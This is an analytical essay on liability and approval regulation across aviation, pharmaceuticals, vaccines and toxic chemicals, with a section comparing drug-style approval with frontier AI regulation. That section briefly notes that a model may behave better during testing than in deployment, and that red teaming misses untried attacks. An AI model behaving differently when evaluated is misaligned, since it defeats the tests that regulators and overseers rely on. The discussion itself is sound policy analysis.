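The American bar is narrower in practice than its wording suggests. In two cases in the 1960s, federal appeals courts decided that it should exclude only the agency's views on the probable cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* accordingly separates the Board accident report, which is inadmissible, from the factual accident report, which contains the results of the investigator's work and is open to litigants to use. In a major investigation, the specialist group heads' reports on the facts also count as factual accident reports. Under *§ 835.4*, investigators may cite their factual report when they testify, but not the Board accident report.

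This distinction has become harder to apply because the format of NTSB reports has changed. Rosa found that by 2018 the NTSB was often publishing a single final report that combined the facts with the probable cause. A federal court in Louisiana struck one of these combined reports from the record, although ten of its twelve pages contained what would once have been the factual report. In another case, the judge refused to let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint to repeat the NTSB's findings without naming the agency. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a similar ruling in Washington state, despite an argument that factual information from the investigation was admissible.

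Claimants can learn a great deal from an inquiry, but they still have to pay experts to analyse the facts again, because courts can exclude experts who rely solely on the investigators' findings. The NTSB's backlog can also delay a lawsuit for a long time while the parties wait for data or wreckage.

### Whether the state pays for a negligent certificate

In July 1973 a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline and the families sued the United States. They argued that the fire had started in a bin for used towels that could not contain it, and that the government had negligently certified the 707 in 1958, because its own regulations required waste bins to be fire-resistant.

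The Supreme Court heard the case together with another, about a small air taxi that caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas in 1968, killing all four people aboard. The owner, John Dowdle, had bought the plane partly because the FAA had approved the installation of its petrol-burning cabin heater. A trial court had found that the installation broke FAA rules and that the government had been negligent in approving it.

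The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government in both cases. Federal law lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over the exercise of a "discretionary function". The Court held that the FAA had exercised such discretion when it chose to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of examining everything. The agency had to balance safety against limited staff, and the Court did not want judges to revisit that choice through damages suits. The exception also covered the inspectors' spot checks, since the claimants alleged only that the inspectors had failed to check particular items.

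Rice (1985) complained in *United States v. Varig* that the decision had further confused the law on negligent inspections. The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, by holding that an official has no discretion to disregard a specific mandatory instruction. But the agency's choice of how much to check is still well protected. The government is therefore unlikely to pay for a fault its reviewers miss, so victims' compensation depends on the manufacturer and the operator.

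### Ending makers' liability for old aircraft

Small aircraft last for decades, and by the 1980s their manufacturers faced lawsuits over aircraft older than many of their pilots. Annual American sales of general aviation aircraft, a category that excludes airliners and military aircraft, fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed liability. Pilots' associations agreed and lobbied for a law that would take away their own members' right to sue.

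The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* barred suits against the maker of a general aviation aircraft if the accident happened more than 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery. It covered aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers and not flying a scheduled service. Installing a new part started a new 18-year period for that part. People who were not aboard could still sue, as could patients travelling for emergency treatment. The maker also lost this protection if it had knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld required information from it, about a matter that caused the harm.

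Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the Act to study how liability affects the people who fly. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. In their model, the maker pays a share $s$ of the loss $L$ from an accident and the owner bears the rest. The owner chooses a level of care $e$, which costs $g(e)$ and raises the probability $\Pi$ of avoiding an accident. He adds care until

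$$(1-s)\,L\,\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial e} = g'(e),$$

that is, until a little more care would cost him as much as it saved him. If $s$ falls to zero, care saves him more and he takes more of it. Normally a manufacturer would respond to lower liability by spending less on safety, so the total effect could go either way. But these manufacturers had designed and built the aircraft at least 18 years earlier, which let the two economists isolate the response of owners and pilots.

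They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they drew half the sample from aircraft that had had at least one, then weighted the data to match the whole fleet. They mainly tested whether accidents fell more after 1994 among aircraft over 18 years old than among younger ones, controlling for the year, the model, the year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of ageing. They also examined how accidents changed as each aircraft turned 18, using only the years after the Act.

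| Comparison | Estimated change in the yearly probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Over-18s before and after the Act | −11.2% (−10.0% to −19.1% with other assumptions about ageing) |
| Aircraft turning 18 after the Act | −11.6% (−6.5% to −8.9% or so with other assumptions) |
| Aircraft aged 17 and 19 only | about −15%, not statistically significant |
| Imaginary Act in 1987 | small increase, not statistically significant |

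The base probability was about 0.74% a year, so the main estimate is a drop of 0.084 percentage points. The test with an imaginary Act makes it less likely that aircraft became safer at age 18 for some other reason. In the published version, the estimated fall was 13.6%, as Tabarrok wrote in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

The most likely explanation is that people flew less and more carefully. The proportion of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying fell by 67% from a small base, though this estimate rests on only two years of data after the Act. The study measured precautions using accidents that investigators attributed solely to the weather, because the pilot's precautions should have had little effect on whether these happened. Among these accidents, aircraft that had lost liability cover were more likely to have been inspected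 in the past year and to have filed a flight plan, and their crews were more likely to be wearing seat belts.

It is less clear which accidents the Act prevented. In the working paper, only minor accidents fell. The estimated drop was nearly 100%, which is implausible, and Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on it. The result is also hard to reconcile with their estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell in the same proportion as the rest. Owners may also have reported fewer minor accidents once a report could no longer help them sue. In the published version, according to Tabarrok, major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure also declined.

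The study does not show that manufacturers' liability is useless. It holds the design of the aircraft constant, so it cannot measure whether the threat of lawsuits had made those designs safer, or whether makers now take less care over faults that will appear after 18 years. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that aviation is heavily regulated and that its customers have plenty of safety information. The owners of old aircraft still had to meet the FAA's maintenance rules, and they had a strong personal reason to avoid crashes. People who don't understand a product's risks, or can do little about them, may not respond the same way.

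### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia and killed 189 people. In March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after take-off in Ethiopia and killed 157. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes both crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. On each flight, a false reading from a single sensor had repeatedly activated MCAS.

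Boeing had certified the MAX as a modification of a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. The FAA had once appointed each of the manufacturer's engineers who acted for it, but by this time it had authorised Boeing to select and manage them in its own unit. The FAA delegated much of the approval work to that unit, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, for which guidance allows a probability of up to $10^{-5}$ per hour, rather than a catastrophic one, for which the limit is $10^{-9}$. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly, and the resulting lower rating made reliance on one sensor acceptable.

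Boeing had evidence against that assumption. Investigators for the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA.

The criminal case concerned a different omission. A group within the FAA still decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing later extended MCAS to operate at low speeds, including soon after take-off, and two of its employees misled the group about the change. The group removed MCAS from its training report, and the manuals did not explain it to pilots. Delegation was therefore only part of the problem, because the FAA would have needed the missing information even if its own engineers had carried out every review.

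After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so on 12 March, a day before the FAA. Recognizing certificates under the Chicago Convention evidently did not oblige them to keep trusting an aircraft once they had evidence against it.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit and assign its own specialists to advise them. It must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new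 feature before it delegates approval of that feature. These rules address the failures of the MAX fairly directly, but they still rely on the manufacturer to report its findings honestly.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and on the same day signed an agreement with the company suspending the case. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that Boeing had to pay a fine of nearly $250 million and set up a $500 million fund for victims' relatives. The largest payment, about $1.77 billion, went to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted the Boeing technical pilot whom prosecutors had charged individually. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms, partly because they let the company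 veto the choice of an independent monitor.

In May 2025 the department changed course and agreed not to prosecute. The Fifth Circuit puts the cost to Boeing at $1.1 billion. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), O'Connor strongly criticised the department's request to dismiss the charge but granted it. He thought the department's professed worry about losing at trial was "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the offence. He also objected that Boeing could now pick its own compliance consultant. But he concluded that a judge could not refuse a dismissal merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest.

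The families also lost on appeal. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit had told them that their challenge to the first agreement was premature, and in March 2026 it held that Boeing's breach had made the challenge moot. Their lawyer called this a bait-and-switch in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

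Civil liability produced more money. Most families settled on undisclosed terms. Chicago juries awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American, and $29 million in August to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish-born United Nations engineer (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). Both victims died in the Ethiopian crash. The awards far exceed the first tier of the Montreal Convention, which binds the airline and does not limit claims against the manufacturer. In September, payments were about to begin from a further $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims (Ryan, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026).

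FAA certification did not protect Boeing from these claims, though whether federal approval should bar lawsuits under state law is contested. The trials probably added little to public knowledge of how certification had failed. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reported that Boeing accepted full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian crash, which left the jury to decide how much it should pay.

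Commercial lawsuits may reveal more. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit overturned a ruling that had let investors sue as a group over Boeing's alleged concealment of safety problems (Law360, *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*). But subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are still pursuing a claim that Boeing overstated the MAX's safety to sell it to them. In August they asked a judge to order a former executive to testify about what Boeing's leaders learned during the aircraft's development (Law360, *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*).

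## Medicines from 1938: proof of safety before sale

An aircraft maker can estimate how often a system will fail from the failure rates of its components. Nobody can predict a new medicine's effects that way, because biologists know too little about how the body will react, so drug regulators depend on experiments, first on animals and then on people. American law required no such experiments before 1938.

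Until 1938, the main federal law on medicines was the U.S. Congress's *Pure Food Act* (1906), which prohibited interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded drugs. A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the official standard of strength, quality or purity, or of the standard its seller claimed. It was misbranded if its label was misleading or failed to disclose certain ingredients, such as alcohol and morphine. The Act banned added poisons in food, including flavourings in confectionery, but not in medicines, so a company could legally sell a poisonous drug with an accurate label.

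### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, worked well against streptococcal infections as a tablet or powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid version, and the firm's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and then sent out 633 shipments. A few simple animal experiments would have shown that the solvent was deadly, and medical journals had already reported that it could damage the kidneys.

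The American Medical Association's chemists ran the missing tests after patients began to die. They gave rats, rabbits and dogs the pure solvent, the pure drug, Massengill's elixir and a copy they mixed themselves. According to an editorial, *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), the solvent made up about 72% of the product and caused the deaths. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105.

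The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and with help from state and local officials it recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize the product because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it. Some doctors hindered the search, perhaps because they feared being held accountable. One told an inspector that five patients had taken the elixir and none had died, when four of them had.

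Massengill's owner denied responsibility and said the firm could not have foreseen the results. But the victims' relatives sued, and by October 1938 had collected more than $150,000, according to TIME's *Massengill Pays*. That was about nine times the $16,800 fine for mislabelling, but less than $1,500 per death.

The episode is a problem for the view that liability alone is enough. The test Massengill skipped was cheap, the injuries were severe and fairly easy to trace, and the company could pay. It was an easy case under the Hand formula, yet the prospect of being sued had not led the company to run the test. One firm's carelessness doesn't show that liability failed to deter others, but the episode was enough to get a stalled drug bill through Congress.

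### The 1938 Act

The U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) prohibited the sale of a new drug across state lines until the maker's application had taken effect. The application had to include the drug's composition, manufacturing methods, proposed label and full reports of any investigations into its safety. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, had to refuse the application if the maker had not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" or if the results did not show that the drug was safe, so inconclusive results were grounds for refusal.

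The law had a large loophole, because a drug could go on sale if the agency was too slow to read the evidence its maker had to supply. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless the Secretary acted, and he could postpone that date only until 180 days after filing. When the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, the agency had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drug applications, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

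### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* notes that one of the first applications Kelsey reviewed was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. She thought the American applicant, the William S. Merrell Company, had failed to prove that the drug was safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe. She kept asking for better evidence despite pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

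Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but many Americans still took it because the 1938 Act exempted drugs intended solely for investigation by qualified experts. Merrell had distributed thalidomide to 1,200 doctors, some of whom treated pregnant women, without the FDA's knowledge. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that 20,000 Americans received the drug in this unregulated trial. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* attributes the births of 17 deformed children in the United States to it.

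Congress responded unanimously with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which made four main changes.

- A new drug could not go on sale until the FDA had approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the maker a hearing, but its silence no longer counted as consent.
- The maker had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. The Act defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts.
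- The FDA could demand the results of animal tests before human trials began, and records of the trials themselves. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, unless they judged this unfeasible or contrary to the patient's interests.
- After approval, the maker had to keep records of patients' experience with the drug and report to the FDA, which could withdraw approval on new evidence.

The demand for evidence of efficacy came from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959 because he believed that patients were paying too much for drugs and that advertisements misled them. It did not come from thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Efficacy also matters for safety, because almost every drug harms somebody and a regulator cannot weigh that harm against a benefit that nobody has measured.

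Section 202 of the amendments preserved state law unless it was in "direct and positive conflict" with the new rules, so patients could continue to sue under state tort law. The Supreme Court cited this provision in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) when it allowed a claim over an approved drug's label. However, it had barred many claims over approved medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

### What each stage of testing can detect

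A new drug now goes through the following stages, although the phases can overlap.

1. In laboratory and animal studies, the developer looks for poisonous effects and a reasonable starting dose. These studies would have caught diethylene glycol. They can miss effects that differ between species: thalidomide causes few malformations in rats but many in rabbits.
2. In phase 1, the developer gives the drug to people for the first time, usually 20 to 80 volunteers or patients. According to eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, researchers typically monitor them closely and study how the body processes the drug. They can detect common side effects, especially those that appear quickly or at higher doses.
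3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take part. Researchers look for early signs that the drug works and for common short-term risks.
4. In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients take part, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) specifies. These trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment and supply most of the safety data. According to the FDA, only about 25% to 30% of drugs in this phase move to the next.
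5. The maker submits all the evidence to the FDA, which decides whether the benefits justify the risks and what the label must say.
6. After approval, the maker and the FDA monitor reports of injuries, and the maker may run further studies, known as phase 4. These can detect rare or delayed harms, as well as harms to kinds of patients whom the earlier trials left out.

A simple calculation shows why the last stage is necessary. Suppose a drug causes a serious injury in a proportion $p$ of patients. The chance that $n$ patients all escape it is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no injuries, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

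$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives the "rule of three":

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the 95% upper bound on the risk of that injury is about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then use the drug, about 1,000 could be injured. The true number may well be zero, but the trial can't show that. With 300 patients, as in a phase 2 trial, the bound is only 1 in 100. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the maker would need 300,000 patients, and few companies could recruit or pay for so many.

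The rule also assumes that later users resemble the trial patients and take the drug for no longer. It works only for injuries that are rare without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and a drug raises the figure to 1.1%. The extra risk is again 1 in 1,000, but a trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. Doctors are unlikely to notice the extra cases either, because each one looks like an ordinary heart attack.

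The FDA therefore approves some drugs before all their harms are known, and somebody has to find those harms and pay for the injuries. Finding them is often slow, because doctors' reports of side effects are mostly voluntary and do not show how many people took the drug without harm. Companies also neglect the studies they promise. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

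### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck had designed Vioxx to avoid this. Merck tested this advantage in a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel problems. But the trial report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, gave a heart attack rate of 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen.

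Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, as aspirin does. VIGOR could not rule this out because nobody in it took a placebo. But including three heart attacks that the published report left out, the Vioxx group had 20 and the naproxen group had 4. For Merck to be right, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin can. In April 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR results to the label, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

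The clearer answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had started to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 patients. Patients had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or other events involving blood clots per 100 patient-years on Vioxx, and 0.78 on placebo. If the same difference held in ordinary use, a million people taking Vioxx for a year would suffer about 7,200 extra events. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

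Litigation then revealed facts that neither the published trials nor the FDA's review had made public. A subpoenaed memo helped the *New England Journal of Medicine* establish that at least two of the VIGOR report's authors had known about the three missing heart attacks in time to include them. The authors replied that the heart attacks had occurred after a preset cut-off date. In 2008 Psaty and Kronmal used documents from the lawsuits to study two trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or cognitive impairment. They found that Merck's internal analysis in April 2001 had counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, and that Merck had not promptly given this analysis to the FDA or the public. Merck rejected their criticism.

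The lawsuits were less effective at establishing who had been harmed. APPROVe implies a relative risk of 1.92, so among patients on Vioxx who had such an event, the proportion who would not have had it otherwise was roughly

$$\frac{1.92-1}{1.92} \approx 48\%.$$

This is just short of the usual more-likely-than-not standard. Individual medical histories can change the odds, and not every court reasons this way, but the Texas Supreme Court applied this reasoning fairly strictly in *Merck v. Garza* (2011). It overturned a verdict for the family of a man who had taken Vioxx for less than a month, because the family lacked reliable studies showing that such use doubled the risk. A drug can therefore injure thousands of people, none of whom can prove that it caused their injury.

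Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, but in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault. To qualify, claimants had to show that they had received at least 30 Vioxx pills and had suffered a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke within two weeks after taking the drug. A points system set each payment, which avoided tens of thousands of separate arguments about causation. In 2011 Merck also agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

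The Vioxx case is good evidence that testing and liability can support each other. The legal claims against Merck were based on its own trials, although this also gives other firms a reason to avoid such trials. The lawsuits revealed weaknesses in how Merck had reported its tests. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order studies and label changes after approval, so it had to rely less on negotiating with manufacturers.

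### Compensation without lawsuits: the vaccine scheme

Congress took a different approach to vaccines. In the early 1980s many parents claimed that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis had caused brain damage in their children. Later research largely failed to confirm this, but the lawsuits threatened the vaccine's supply. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), manufacturers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

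The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation programme, which opened in 1988. The claimant files a petition against the government instead of suing the manufacturer, and a judicial officer called a special master decides it without a jury. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If the case fits the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. If it does not fit, the claimant must prove that the vaccine caused the injury. The claimant does not have to show negligence or a defect in either case.

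The money comes from a tax on vaccines, which Congress set in 1997 at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The fund also pays the lawyers in many unsuccessful cases, which makes it easier for people with uncertain claims to find a lawyer. By 2024 it had paid out about $5 billion.

A claimant can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, but the Act makes such suits hard to win. In *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. The majority reasoned that Congress had left the design of vaccines to the FDA and other federal programmes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the decision created a "regulatory vacuum", because the FDA approves a vaccine if it is safe and effective but does not require the maker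 to adopt a safer design when one becomes available.

Congress deliberately replaced liability with this scheme, and had good reason to, because losing a vaccine could do more harm than its side effects. But the tax does not depend on a vaccine's safety record, so it gives the maker no incentive to make the vaccine safer. Claimants also have no automatic right to the manufacturer's files, so the process is unlikely to reveal the kind of documents that emerged in the Vioxx litigation.

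Safety therefore depends more on surveillance after vaccines are in use. The 1986 Act required doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries after vaccination, and a national reporting system has collected these reports since 1990. The system helped reveal a risk from RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that the FDA licensed in August 1998. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with one in the smaller placebo group, a difference too small to be conclusive. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of the condition, and health officials suspended use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at about 1 in 10,000, and the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

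### Drug-style approval for AI

Some people want to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in the same way as drugs. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like regime to Congress. Carpenter and Ezell, of Harvard, asked whether this could work. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. A regulator can insist on careful tests because it can refuse the product. Regulators are also usually harder to satisfy than a firm's own managers, so firms test more than they otherwise would. And because drug companies earn most of their profits from new products, they want to keep the trust of the agency that will judge their next one.

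They identify several conditions that made this system workable for drugs. Frontier AI meets few of them well.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | A molecule with a known structure | Developers and users can modify a model after its approval |
| Identifiable firms | Patents and costly trials make them visible | A few leading developers, but many others adapt and deploy their models |
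| Measurable harms | Known types of injury, with rates from large samples | Many possible harms, often without reliable probabilities |
| Visible testing | The FDA follows trials roughly as they happen | Developers do much of their testing in private |
| Control over unapproved products | Insurers, doctors and pharmacies help to exclude them | Secret, foreign or stolen models could escape control |

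Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the measurement of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. Testers often look for dangerous behaviour by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, but they can only try what they have thought of. Similarly, regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during a test than in use.

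The rule of three helps show the limits of the analogy. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is again about 1 in 1,000 for similar requests. But people who want to misuse the model will search for requests that work, so the random sample is weak evidence of how often they will succeed. The rule also can't be used to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that a model could cause only once.

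Approval before sale may also come too late for AI. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unsold and harms nobody, whereas someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. An AI regulator might therefore need to approve large training runs as well as products. This could be easier to enforce than it sounds, because such runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But it would involve the regulator much more deeply in a company's research than controlling sales does.

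Even so, Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval for AI is possible. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a veto over new medicines and took most of a century to develop, alongside pharmacology and statistics. Governments could start with registration, incident reports and better evaluations, then use the results to decide what an approval standard should contain. Competition between countries need not weaken the rules either. European drug regulation was once looser than American and later became stricter. Carpenter adds in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments with them less risky.

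The main objection to this gradual approach, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harms might be impossible to recover from. Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 only after people had died or suffered severe injuries. Acting only after harm is a poor precedent for a technology whose first disaster could be far larger, which is a reason to set some binding limits before the tests are as good as clinical trials.

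Carpenter and Ezell also note that drug approval works alongside other controls. Doctors' professional standards and the tort system help govern how people use a drug after it reaches the market, and comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage. An AI regulator that copied only the FDA's approval process would lack many of the safeguards that make it tolerable for that process to miss a problem.

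## Chemicals, asbestos and tobacco: when lawsuits discourage testing

People who sued Merck over Vioxx could rely on Merck's own clinical trials, but someone who develops cancer after twenty years of working with an industrial solvent may have no studies, because American law let most chemicals go on sale untested. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that liability law was partly to blame for the missing studies. Margaret Berger, another American law professor, made a similar case the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. She wrote that a company may sensibly decide that it is not in its interest to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan cites both articles in describing the same incentive among AI developers.

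### Why a manufacturer may prefer not to know

In a toxic tort case, meaning a lawsuit over harm from a poisonous substance, the claimant must show that the substance can cause her kind of illness and that it caused hers. If nobody has studied the substance, she usually loses on the first point, and the court never considers how careless the maker was. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". The timing of her illness proves little, because most cancers appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. She could hardly afford to run the study herself, since a test for carcinogenicity cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s.

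A manufacturer that does test may worsen its legal position. A bad result can give claimants the proof of causation they lacked. It also shows that the manufacturer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Some states protect manufacturers whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed. But claimants can often choose to sue in a state without this protection, and in a state that has it, a jury may still decide that the research fell slightly short. In either case, claimants can use the manufacturer's study against it.

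The market does little to correct this. Buyers tend to assume products are safe and rarely trace an illness to its source. If a maker proves that a chemical is safe, its competitors can sell the same chemical without paying for the research.

Wagner blames firms for only some of the gaps in the evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals, as the rule of three implies, and keep another three million for comparison. No laboratory will run a test that large. But in 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, identified 33 standard tests for long-term hazards and thought that one or two of them were enough for a first screening. Wagner criticizes firms for skipping even those one or two tests.

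The same council estimated that no toxicity information existed for about 80% of the 48,523 industrial chemicals then in commerce. The figure was 38% for pesticide ingredients and 25% for drug ingredients, many of which the law required firms to test. This fits Wagner's argument, although drug companies would have needed some toxicity data anyway to choose a dose. Firms had also tested chemicals with annual production above a million pounds no more often than the rest, which is stronger support for the argument. Widely used chemicals usually expose more people, so if fear of lawsuits encouraged testing, firms should have tested them more.

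### A numerical example

Suppose a product will earn $20 million and has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do $100 million of harm. If the firm has not tested it, victims of a dangerous product have a 20% chance of winning full compensation. The firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is

$$20 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 18.$$

For $1 million the firm can run a test that always gives the right answer, and withdraw the product if it is dangerous. Its expected profit is then

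$$0.9 \times 20 - 1 = 17,$$

so it does not test. Society has to count all the harm, whoever ends up paying for it.

| | Firm's expected profit | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $18 million | $10 million |
| Test | $17 million | $17 million |

If $q$ is the victims' chance of winning, an untested product earns the firm $20 - 10q$ million dollars on average. Testing pays when this falls below 17 million dollars, which happens when $q$ exceeds 30%. If $q$ is 20%, a dangerous product earns 20 million dollars and costs the same amount in expected damages, so the firm breaks even on it and gains nothing by learning that it is dangerous. If $q$ is 30%, withdrawing a dangerous product saves 10 million dollars, and a one in ten chance of saving that amount just covers the cost of the test.

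Raising victims' chances of winning in court is not enough to make a firm test if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages. Even if victims were certain to win, a firm that could pay at most $25 million would expect to pay $17.5 million if it skipped the test, and it still would not run it.

### An insulation worker and a rat laboratory

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969. He died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, before his lawsuit reached trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit noted that no manufacturer had tested how its products affected the workers who used them. The court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, which includes a duty to test it, and upheld the jury's verdict for Borel's widow.

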